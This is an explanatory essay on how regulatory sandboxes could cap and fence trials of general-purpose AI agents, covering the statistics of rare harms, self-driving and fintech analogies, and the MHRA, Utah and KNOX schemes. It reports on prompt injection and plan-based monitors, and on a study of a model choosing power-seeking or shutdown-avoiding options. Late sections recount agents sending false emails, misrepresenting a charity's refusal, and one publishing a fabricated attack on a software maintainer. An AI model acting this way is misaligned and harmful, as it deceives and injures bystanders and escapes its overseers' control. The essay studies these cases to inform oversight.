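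A draft House bill would raise the cap to 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that the committee responsible for vehicle safety had passed part of its transport legislation without any major provisions on autonomous vehicles. The House's main transport bill also omitted the SELF DRIVE Act, the leading House bill on the subject, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

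| Scheme | What the cap counts | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK FCA sandbox | Customers and transactions | Set for each test | Typically three to six months |
| Arizona fintech sandbox | Consumers, and money per consumer | 10,000 people, or 17,500 with approval | 24 months |
| UK Digital Securities Sandbox | Value of securities outstanding | £600 million in government bonds at first | Staged, with limits rising at each gate |
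| US vehicle exemption | Vehicles sold | 2,500 in any 12 months | Two years, renewable |

None of these caps limits how much a self-driving car or an AI agent does in a day. A robotaxi that runs from morning to midnight passes far more pedestrians than a car its owner drives to work, yet each counts as one vehicle. Similarly, a volunteer who asks the assistant to write to every member of a club still counts as one person.

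### Limits that AI companies set themselves

AI companies have capped access to some of their own products without a regulator requiring it. In August 2025 Anthropic began its first pilot of an agent that acts inside a web browser, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. This is the closest real counterpart to the invented trial, which is twice as large. Anthropic chose the number, could raise it whenever it was satisfied with the results, and later widened access in steps.

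Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld it from the public and offered it to several dozen selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

The number of organisations is a poor measure of exposure in that case, because one organisation may employ thousands of people, and a flaw in a widely used program affects everyone who runs it. The Mythos restriction also had a different purpose from the browser pilot, which limited how many users a faulty agent could hurt. The restriction was meant to keep a powerful tool away from people who would use it against others, so who the users are matters more than how many there are.

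A company profits from lifting its own cap on user numbers, which weakens the cap as a safeguard. A regulator's cap usually limits a firm's trial but not the product's eventual audience, so protecting that audience depends on how much the trial can reveal about use on a larger scale.

### What it means to see no harm

Whether a trial is "statistically relevant", in the FCA's phrase, depends on the question it is meant to answer. Small trials are good at measuring effects that are frequent and easy to record. If 200 of the 2,000 volunteers complain that the assistant misreads dates, the company can estimate the complaint rate at 10%, give or take 1.3 percentage points. The FCA's review of the UK sandbox reported that, in one early test, customers using a savings product saved significantly more than a comparable control group.

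In *AI and regulatory sandboxes* (Hodge, 2026), Tina Herbing of the law firm Gorrissen Federspiel points out that small scale and fixed time limits often prevent companies from learning how a product will perform at a larger scale. Molly Su of King & Wood Mallesons advises companies to ask beforehand whether the limited version will still produce meaningful data about the real business.

For rare harms the difficulty can be made exact. Suppose each of *n* participants has the same chance *p* of suffering a particular harm, and that one person's luck has no bearing on another's. Each participant escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the value of *p* at which a completely harm-free trial would happen only 5% of the time:

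(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. Therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a trial with *n* people produces no cases of a harm, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 2,000 people, the bound is about 0.15%, or one person in 667.

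| Participants, none harmed | Upper bound on the rate | Cases among 100 million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Anthropic's browser pilot) | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 2,000 (the invented trial) | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| 10,000 (Arizona's standard cap) | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 17,500 (Arizona's raised cap) | 0.017% | 17,000 |

The 0.15% figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero. A company with good reason from its laboratory tests to expect safety can reasonably believe the rate is much lower than the bound, but the trial itself has added little to that evidence.

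The calculation also assumes that volunteers notice and report every harm. If they report only one in five, the trial in effect covers only 400 people, and the bound rises to 0.75%. Underreporting seems likely for embarrassing harms, such as the assistant sending a private message to the wrong colleague, and for harms the volunteer never finds out about.

### Counting weeks instead of people

A company might object that the trial shows more than this because it lasts 26 weeks. If each of its 52,000 user-weeks were a separate experiment, the bound would fall to 3/52,000, or about 0.006% a week. Even that bound would not be very reassuring for a product with 100 million weekly users, since it allows about 5,800 cases a week.

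The user-weeks are not independent, however, because the same people return each week. A volunteer who checks every draft before it goes out will probably still do so in week 20, and one who tends to believe everything the assistant writes will keep doing so for months. So 26 weeks without an incident from a careful volunteer are mostly evidence about careful people.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for repeated observations. If *m* is the number of weeks per person and ρ (rho) measures how strongly one person's weeks resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical weeks, then

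effective sample = total user-weeks / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

It is only a rough guide when no harm has occurred, but it shows how quickly the extra weeks lose their value.

| Resemblance between one person's weeks (ρ) | Effective sample | Upper bound per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52,000 | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | about 14,900 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | about 3,900 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.15% |

Nobody knows ρ before the trial, and it will differ between harms. I expect it to be low for random software errors and high for harms that depend on a user's personality or health.

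The 2,000 volunteers are not fully independent of each other, because they all use the same model. A single bad update affects everyone in the same week, and an attacker who finds a working trick can use it on many accounts at once. The trial could have 25 quiet weeks and then a hundred cases in the last one. Adding volunteers would not help much, because the company would need to sample more attackers and updates, and a 26-week trial includes few of either.

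### The same sum for cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did this calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American roads then averaged 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than that average. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

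The federal exemption allows a larger fleet. With 2,500 vehicles, each would have to drive 110,000 miles to reach a total of 275 million, which would take half a year of nonstop driving. Robotaxis have to charge and need passengers, so 50,000 miles a year is a more reasonable assumption, and at that rate the fleet would need 2.2 years. A company that added vehicles steadily, reaching 5,000 at the end of a two-year exemption, would cover about 250 million miles at the same rate, slightly short of the total.

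The exemption allows just about enough driving to answer the most basic question about deaths, if nobody dies. That is a coincidence, because Congress wrote the cap decades before anyone ran robotaxis. If one person dies, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so evidence about them accumulates sooner.

Strictly, this also requires the cars' software to stay the same. A company that updates its software every month tests a slightly different system each time, and must argue that the miles driven on earlier versions still count. AI companies have the same problem when they replace the model behind a product, which they may do several times a year.

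Trials of self-driving cars are easier to judge than trials of general-purpose AI because police and hospitals have counted road deaths for decades, which gives a human rate to compare with. There is no comparable record of how often people send ruinous emails, so even a company with perfect data from its AI trial would have trouble deciding how low the AI's rate should be.

### A harm common enough to see

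Some serious problems with general-purpose AI are not that rare. In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a post about its work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The post estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania (quoted in Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of potential suicidal planning or intent (reported in Windows Central, *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

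If the 2,000 volunteers resembled ChatGPT's users, an average of 1.4 would show signs of psychosis or mania each week, and three would show signs of suicidal planning. In a given week, there would be about a one-in-four chance that no one showed signs of psychosis or mania, and a one-in-twenty chance that no one showed signs of suicidal planning. Over 26 weeks, the company should expect about 36 user-weeks with signs of psychosis or mania and 78 with signs of suicidal planning. All 36 could come from two people who were ill for most of the trial, so the number of user-weeks doesn't show how many people were affected.

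A trial of this size would therefore probably include people in crisis, though the company might not recognise them. If the company used a program to flag worrying conversations, and it wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand each week, there would be about two false alarms a week, compared with 1.4 real cases of psychosis or mania. With so few cases, people could read every flagged conversation, which is one advantage of a small trial over a mass release.

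Even if the company recognised the cases, it would not know whether its product had caused or worsened them. OpenAI's figures measure signs of distress in conversations, and some of those users would have been just as ill without a chatbot. To find out, the company would need a comparison group without the assistant. If the assistant doubled the weekly rate of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.14%, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting an increase of half would take about 112,000 in each. A trial of 2,000 people would very likely miss even a doubling, which would be a scandal in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

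Harm looks rarer when it is counted per message than when it is counted per user. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users, and signs of suicidal planning in 0.05% of messages and 0.15% of users. A company could make harm look rarer by reporting it per message, so a plan should fix the unit before the trial starts.

Recruitment makes harm harder to detect, because organisers may need to keep vulnerable people out, as van de Poel's conditions suggest. Screening out volunteers with a history of psychosis is responsible, but it also removes most of the people who could have revealed the problem. A clean result then applies to a healthier population than the one that will get the product. I don't think this justifies enrolling people who would be in danger, but it is a reason to state the exclusion next to the result.

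### Forecasting what has not happened yet

The rule of three treats all harmless outcomes alike, whether the system was far from giving a harmful answer or very close to giving one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to use this difference. Most of them work at Anthropic, whose models they tested.

Because a model's answers vary, each request has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, called its elicitation probability. If a tester sends a request 100 times and the model refuses 99 times, the elicitation probability is roughly 1%. A test that sent the request only once would most likely have recorded a refusal.

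Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the forecast concerns how high these will go as more requests come in. Let Q(*n*) be the level that only one request in *n* reaches. A test with 1,000 requests gives a fair idea of Q(100), and a shaky one of Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) lies outside the data. To get there, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score,

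ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises as *p* rises. A branch of statistics about extreme events, such as floods, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If ψ(*n*) is the score that one request in *n* reaches, then approximately

ln(1/*n*) = *a* × ψ(*n*) + *b*

This is a straight line. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the larger *n*, and convert the score back into a probability.

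The main experiment used a model to write 100,000 requests designed to extract instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It then compared forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off.

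Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

A second experiment looked at behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and varied the instructions that set up its role. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that a model's choice on such a question may not match what it does in a more open situation.

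Forecasting could let a regulator use a small trial to estimate risks at a larger scale. Suppose the 2,000 volunteers each make 20 requests a week, for a total of about a million over the whole trial. The experiments extrapolated by up to a factor of 1,000, so forecasts from this trial could reach about a billion requests. At the same pace, 100 million users would make that many in half a week. The researchers expect the trend to continue further, but they didn't test this because it would take millions to billions of requests.

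The method also assumes that requests in the test and after release come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of requests, and they point out that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. Both matter for the invented assistant. People who write malicious web pages will start to target it once it has enough users to be worth the effort, so the trial's million requests contain almost nothing like the attacks that come later. The method also scores one request at a time, so it can miss a user who grows more dependent or deluded over three months of conversation without ever sending a message that looks dangerous when replayed alone.

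I think the forecasts are useful mainly as a reason to stop. If the forecast risk reaches an unacceptable level well before the planned number of users, the company has found a problem it would have missed by looking only at whether the trial caused harm. A forecast of low risk deserves much less trust because it leaves out so much.

In the invented trial, the company may not replace volunteers who drop out, because that would expose more than 2,000 people in all. Before enrolment, it must write down which harms a trial of this size can detect and at what rate per person. For harms rarer than one person in 667, it may not cite the absence of cases as evidence of safety. With the volunteers' consent, it also replays their requests in its isolated test environment, where it can run each request hundreds of times without sending any emails.

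## What the system is allowed to do

A cap of 2,000 people and 26 weeks does not limit what the assistant may do inside each volunteer's mailbox. In older fields, the firm and the regulator write down which conditions or transactions the product covers before a trial starts, and anything else is not allowed. For general-purpose AI, such a description is hard to write and hard to enforce.

### Limits that someone can write down in advance

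SAE's standard J3016 defines a self-driving car's operational design domain as the conditions the car is built for, which can include places, times of day, roads, speeds and weather. The international standard ISO 34503 supplies a common vocabulary for these conditions, grouping them into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environment (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the car's own speed). Using these terms, a company could declare that its cars drive on mapped city streets at up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night, but not in snow.

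A map or a sensor can check each of those conditions while the car is moving. Under J3016, when a condition stops holding, a Level 4 system has to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe. A Level 3 system may ask the driver to take over. If it starts to snow, the trip ends, and the company's evidence about driving in dry weather is still as good as it was.

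A fintech trial covers one named product, which can perform only the transactions its programmers coded. A money-transfer app can't make loans, because it contains no code for lending. If a permitted transaction could still do too much damage, the regulator limits its size, as Arizona does for each transfer, and the software checks every request against that limit.

In both fields, someone can name the out-of-bounds cases beforehand, and the product can detect them and do something safe. An email assistant may not even have a safe fallback. If it cancels a volunteer's dentist appointment and stops before booking another, the volunteer is worse off than if it had carried on.

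### Why general-purpose AI is hard to fence

A language model accepts any text that someone types, pastes or hides in a web page, whereas a payment form accepts only amounts and account numbers. The model also has no separate channel for instructions, which makes prompt injection possible.

Even a narrow product can have this problem. TORTUS, a British tool that listens to medical consultations and drafts the clinical notes, has a box where the clinician can type extra context. The company's test prompts for that box include a request for the patient's most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan, which are outside the tool's stated purpose. The example comes from the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a set of company-written reports published by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

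General-purpose AI also has no single intended purpose. In medical device law, a manufacturer's stated purpose for a product determines whether it counts as a medical device, which risk class it falls into and what evidence it needs. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), existing guidance largely assumes a "static, well-bounded, and functionally deterministic system". TORTUS only writes documents, but it fits that assumption poorly because staff use it in general practice, hospitals, emergency care and ambulance services, with hundreds of note templates that they can customise.

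People use general-purpose assistants for a much wider range of tasks. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, used software to sort a large sample of consumer messages by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. These topics are far too broad to define what a system is allowed to do, since "practical guidance" ranges from exercise plans to school tutoring.

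Some abilities come to light only after release. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to questions for an OpenAI model that was already on sale. The model's score on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, although nobody had changed the model. A regulator who had listed its abilities a month earlier would have recorded it as bad at arithmetic. More recently, companies in the MHRA's programme that build on another firm's model reported that the model can acquire functions without any single change they could identify.

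Each added tool gives the system new actions, and the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of tools. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) ran the experiments in *KNOX* with 40 simulated applications, such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub, which together offer 333 tools. These can form 110,556 sequences of two different tools. Nearly all are harmless, but reading a patient's lab results and then sending an email can be an unlawful disclosure, even if the agent has permission for each step. A web browser or a command line is even harder to limit, because that one tool can do whatever the websites or the computer allow.

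Users also drift towards uses nobody planned. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later, and that this came more from existing users changing how they used the product than from new users. A list of permitted tasks that suits the volunteers in week 1 may therefore suit them badly by week 26.

Some of the drift is into sensitive areas. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health or wellbeing. Medical device law may cover some of these products and not others, so people with similar problems can get help under quite different rules.

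### Utah's list of treatments

A sandbox can regain a boundary by restricting the system's outputs more tightly than its inputs. Utah has done this with prescriptions, using its power to relax licensing rules for a trial.

An earlier pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A renewal is fairly contained because a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, so the remaining question is whether the patient should keep taking it.

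Since October 2026, the newer pilot has gone further by letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The system can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

Oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

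The rule of three gives a rough idea of what each stage can show. If physicians object to none of the first 100 prescriptions, the upper bound on the rate of objectionable ones is 3%, and 500 without an objection would lower it to 0.6%. That is decent evidence about common mistakes but very little about rare ones, such as missing a serious skin disease that looks like acne in a photograph.

The list probably does more to limit harm than the review does. A prescription names a drug, so ordinary software can compare it with the list, and the worst prescription the system can issue is an unsuitable skin treatment. The list can't prevent a missed diagnosis, though, and a patient with something worse than acne may try the prescribed cream for two months before seeing anyone.

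The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla relief from state rules "solely as outlined in the Proposal", meaning Nolla's final proposal and safety protocol. Nolla may not use that relief to provide any other service, and all parties must sign any amendment. Eczema is not in the proposal, so if the system started prescribing for it, that would fall outside the relief without any need to settle the system's intended purpose. Nolla may pass patient data only to hosting firms, pharmacies, treating providers and a few others, and may not sell it.

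This works because the product has only one output that matters. An email assistant has no equivalent of the drug list, because the harm a message can do depends on its wording and its recipient.

### What the AI Airlock learned about fixing a purpose

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox for AI in medical devices. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, chosen from 51 applications. Two of them are directly relevant to whether a company can restrict a language model to a stated purpose.

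TORTUS's purpose statement covers clinical documentation and rules out replacing a professional's decisions on diagnosis, prescribing or treatment. On that basis, the company self-certified the tool in the lowest risk class.

TORTUS built what it calls a drift metric to measure how often the notes strayed from this purpose. Software split each note into short pieces and compared them with the transcript and anything the clinician had typed. A language model, GPT-5.2, then assessed whether each unsupported piece would change a diagnosis or medication, or plausibly affect clinical decisions in some other way. A single such piece was enough to count the whole note as having drifted.

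The company applied the metric to simulated consultations, each with an added prompt meant to push the system off its task, and to 580 real ones. It ran the real consultations through a parallel copy of the system, so the test changed nothing that clinicians saw. The test compared the Context Guardrail, which screens what users type into the box, with the Shell, which checks the draft note and removes or rewrites unsupported statements.

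| Safeguards running | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

TORTUS's statistical analysis found that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect on real consultations, although it looks moderately useful in the last column. Measured as a share of text rather than of notes, drift fell only from 2.9% to 2.8%. MHRA's case study suggests that the guardrail, which filters out attempts to manipulate the tool, has little to catch because real clinicians rarely make them. A company that had tested only with planted prompts would have greatly overestimated the guardrail's effect in practice.

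Even with both safeguards on, one real note in five contained a flagged statement. TORTUS counted 53,681 consultations in a seven-day sample. If the 20% rate held for those, about 10,700 notes would have contained a flagged statement before the clinician checked them. Users must review each note, but MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes delegates' concern that clinicians stop checking carefully as they come to trust the tool.

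How alarming the 20% is depends on what counts as leaving the intended purpose. In one flagged case from the simulated set, the note recorded advice that nobody had given, to seek help if the patient's breathing got worse. This error could matter, but the system was still writing a note. Treating every consequential error as a change of function stretches the idea of intended purpose quite far.

The metric checks only for unsupported statements, so it would pass a note that reports the consultation accurately but orders the findings so that they point to a diagnosis. It also relies on a language model's judgement, and a different Airlock project, on hospital discharge summaries, found such judgements insufficient as the only form of assurance.

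The other product was Nu, an AI health coach that the digital healthcare provider Numan presents as a wellness tool and not a medical device. Participants in a February 2026 workshop considered at what point planned features, such as explanations of a user's blood tests, would make it a medical device. They saw general tips on diet and exercise as wellness. Their view shifted when the product combined clinician-reviewed test results, a long-term memory of the user and advice specific to the user's condition, even though each of these features was low-risk on its own.

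Context could change how delegates classified the same statement. They saw a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps as ordinary lifestyle advice, but thought it could be medical advice for a patient on obesity medication. They gave weight to disclaimers and to the verbs in a purpose statement when discussing products in the abstract, but went mostly by what the product did when shown realistic scenarios.

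Delegates concluded that disclaimers alone offer too little protection and suggested technical limits, such as restricting answers to predefined uses and switching off diagnostic output in tools not for clinical use. MHRA adds that companies should periodically review how their features work together, because reviewing new features one at a time can miss their combined effect.

MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) lists updated guidance on intended purpose among the regulator's recommendations. The regulator's next round of trials will focus on monitoring devices after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). That focus suits the findings, because if a product can move outside its intended purpose without anyone changing it, a better-worded statement of that purpose won't be enough.

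### KNOX and a new boundary for every request

Utah and the Airlock both start from one purpose for the whole product, while KNOX sets new limits each time a user asks for something. KNOX is a technical system for limiting and recording what an agent does, though Duddu and colleagues call it a regulatory sandbox. A regulator could use it within a trial.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch product reviews, summarise them and email the summary to a colleague. Before any outside material reaches the system, a planning model reads the request and writes out the expected tool calls in order. KNOX turns this plan into a list of permissions for that one request. The list also covers which operating system functions the tools may use, which data-protection laws apply, and when the agent must stop.

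A separate model, the executor, then does the work. Only the executor reads web pages and emails, so it is the part a prompt injection can mislead. Before each action, a monitor compares the proposed tool, its settings and its position in the sequence with the plan, and blocks anything that differs. If a review contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox, the executor may try to do so, but the monitor will block it because forwarding isn't in the plan.

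KNOX uses another language model to assess whether a disclosure is lawful, because exact comparison can't settle this. The assessment is based on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, it may be lawful for a hospital to send lab results to an insurer for payment but not to a marketing company.

A log with cryptographically linked entries records every action and every decision to allow or block it, so later tampering can be detected. The whole process runs in protected areas of the computer's chips, which sign the log. Regulators in several countries can then check the log independently without access to the developer's model.

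Duddu and colleagues tested this on 400 simulated cases, plus 150 disclosures for the legal check, with three openly available models as executors.

| What the monitor checks | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls against the plan | 100% | 100% |
| Use of the operating system | 100% | 100% |
| Conditions for stopping | 100% | 100% |
| EU and US data-protection law | 82% to 100%, depending on the executor | 90% to 96% |

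The perfect scores come largely from the design, because the monitor allows only what matches. The operating-system result also depended on restrictions in the operating system itself, because a tool can misuse the computer from inside its own program, where the monitor can't detect it. In a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped only 74% of the violations, and these restrictions stopped the rest. The checks and the signed record added less than 1% to the running time.

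The legal check is less certain, and the evidence for it is thin. The test set had only 75 unlawful disclosures, so even if the monitor caught all of them with a given executor, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 4%. With one of the three executors, the monitor missed nearly a fifth of them.

KNOX was tested with stand-in tools that returned placeholder answers, so the tests left out much that matters in a live trial, such as the disorder of a real mailbox. The monitor also blocks harmless departures from the plan, such as an extra search that would have helped. Duddu and colleagues accept this drawback for a sandbox and suggest that regulators could set a maximum rate of blocked actions as a condition for release. That rate would be hard to interpret, because a low one may mean that the agent is reliable or that nobody attacked it during the test, and a high one may only mean that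 the planning model writes poor plans.

The plan also comes from whatever the user asks. KNOX protects users from attackers who plant instructions in outside material, but it treats the user's request as legitimate. If a volunteer asks the assistant for 500 insulting letters, the plan will be to write them. KNOX therefore does little about users who drift to new purposes, and a trial would still need a separate list of what anyone may ask for.

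Exact plans suit tasks with predictable steps. An agent asked to "answer whatever needs answering in my inbox" can't make a definite plan until it has read the inbox, including anything an attacker has sent. For chatbots without tools, Duddu and colleagues propose that a language model judge each exchange, but this relies again on the kind of judgement that the Airlock found insufficient by itself.

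### Whether a fenced system still tests the general one

The narrower the limits, the less a trial resembles the product that prompted it. A company that tests a general-purpose assistant only on appointments will learn only how people use an appointment assistant. A tight list of permitted tasks also removes from the trial the harms most typical of general systems, such as unplanned uses or growing emotional dependence. Nolla's pilot can't show how a chatbot would respond to a patient with chest pain.

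This objection has little force if the company goes on to sell the product with the same limits, since the trial tested that product. It is stronger if the company releases the underlying assistant without those limits and cites the trial as evidence of safety, because the trial tested a different product. Utah's contract partly guards against this during the trial, as the relief it grants doesn't cover any other service.

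The usual approach is to add tasks one at a time. Self-driving companies expand this way, adding another district or kind of weather once they have evidence from the last one. If complaints jump after a company adds a task, it knows where to look first.

Adding tasks one at a time is slow, however. With a new task every four weeks, a 26-week trial reaches about six. Each task also gets a smaller sample than the trial as a whole. If only 300 of the 2,000 volunteers ever let the assistant arrange travel and none of them is harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 1%. Tasks also interact, as the workshop on Nu showed for features. Six tasks make 15 pairs to check, and twenty make 190. No number of added tasks covers "anything a user might type", so the company eventually has to take a step that the earlier ones did not test.

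Tight limits on a sandboxed system may not stop volunteers from using AI for the excluded purposes, because they can still use other chatbots. Delegates at the MHRA workshop worried that strong restrictions on regulated health tools would send people to general-purpose models without such restrictions. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, a rule that would apply far beyond any single trial. A company that blocks health questions in a sandbox may learn less about them while volunteers ask them elsewhere.

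A better compromise is to treat actions and conversation differently. The kinds of action that change something outside the conversation, such as sending, paying or deleting, are few enough to list, and ordinary software can withhold the tools for them whatever the language model produces. Topics of conversation are too many to list, and checks on them depend on a model's judgement. A regulator could therefore limit actions strictly and add them in stages while leaving conversation fairly open, which would keep much of what makes the system general.

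Open conversation still has risks, as OpenAI's estimates of users in distress show, and a list of permitted actions doesn't reduce them. Managing these risks requires monitoring and people who can respond to what it finds. Blocked requests are useful evidence of what volunteers wanted the assistant to do, but not of how well it would have gone.

In the invented trial, the company and the regulator agree on a list of actions the assistant may take. From the first day, it may read and sort a volunteer's mail, open public web pages and draft messages. From week 5 it may send a message once the volunteer has approved it, and from week 13 it may send routine messages about appointments without asking each time. It has no tools for making payments, deleting mail or submitting web forms, and software outside the language model enforces this. Volunteers may talk to it about anything, but the company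 instructs it to refuse uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, such as ranking job applicants. That limit is weaker because it depends on the model recognising such requests. The company logs every request the assistant turns down. The company may add an action only with the regulator's written agreement, after repeating the earlier tests with the new action switched on.

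## People and systems outside the trial

The limits described so far apply to the 2,000 volunteers and to what the assistant may do for them. But the assistant also emails other people, most of whom will never have heard of the trial. They are bystanders, meaning people or organisations affected by a trial they never enrolled in. If each volunteer's assistant writes to only 50 different people, the trial could contact 100,000 bystanders. An exposure cap limits the total harm only if the harm stays with the people the company counts towards the cap.

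### Bystanders of a car, a payment and an agent

A self-driving test car can injure only people near it. Pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to the test, but the regulator can limit how many of them the test affects by restricting the roads, hours and speeds. A crash is also obvious, and the victim can usually find out whose car was involved.

In a fintech trial, the bystanders are mostly counterparties, such as a landlord waiting for a transfer or the bank that receives it. Their direct loss rarely exceeds the value of the transaction. Under Arizona's standard limits, a missing transfer costs the landlord at most $2,500, though late rent may cause further trouble. A trial can also affect the wider market, so the Bank of England caps the total value of securities in its sandbox.

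An agent can email someone on another continent as easily as a neighbour, and it can harm people in ways that a monetary limit would not catch, such as by making a false accusation. It may also write about people who never see the text, place orders with suppliers, or visit websites whose owners object to automated visitors. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon with its users' permission but without Amazon's.

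Some people become bystanders before an assistant sends anything, because it can read a volunteer's mailbox from the first day. That mailbox might contain a sister's medical news or a colleague's complaint about their manager.

| Trial | Typical bystanders | What limits their exposure | Do they know about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Other road users | Distance from the car | Almost always, after a crash |
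| Payment product | Recipients, banks, the market | Value of the transactions | Usually, when money is missing |
| General-purpose agent | Anyone it contacts, describes, buys from or reads about | Only what the trial plan or the software restricts | Often not |

A test can have bystanders even without volunteers. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached another company's systems.

### What agents with live access have done

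The AI Village is a public experiment by Sage, an American non-profit. Since April 2025 it has given AI agents from several companies their own computers, internet access, email accounts and open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* justifies live access on the grounds that standard benchmarks don't show what an agent does with a goal such as raising money for charity.

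In autumn 2025, four of the agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the messages contained false statements. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. This error protected the public, but a more capable model would have found the real addresses.

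The charity Heifer International twice declined to use a benefits-screening tool that the agents had built. One agent recorded the refusal as a form of validation and told the others. The agents later told other charities by email that Heifer was using the tool around the world. Heifer's staff had already received unwanted emails, and they could not correct the false claims without seeing the emails sent to the other charities.

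In the week of Christmas 2025, the organisers gave the agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness". The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators, and stopped after complaints, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). One recipient was Rob Pike, a creator of the programming language Go, who responded furiously in public. Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The agent that emailed Pike found his address in the public record of a code change and sent the message about six minutes later.

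The message to Pike ended with a notice that conversations with the system are published online by default. A stranger who replied to complain could therefore end up in the experiment's public record.

Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, replied that the wasted time was probably minimal. That is fair for any one recipient, since an unwanted email takes seconds to delete. He also wrote that people had reacted more negatively than the team predicted, and that the team should probably have told the agents earlier not to send unsolicited email.

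An agent called MJ Rathbun did more damage to one person, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python plotting library matplotlib. In February 2026 he rejected the agent's code because the project requires a human contributor who understands each change. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had researched his past work and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology.

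The agent's anonymous operator came forward some days later and described the project as a kind of social experiment. The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep it from leaking the operator's personal data, but this isolation did not protect Shambaugh. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to answer them without checking first. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

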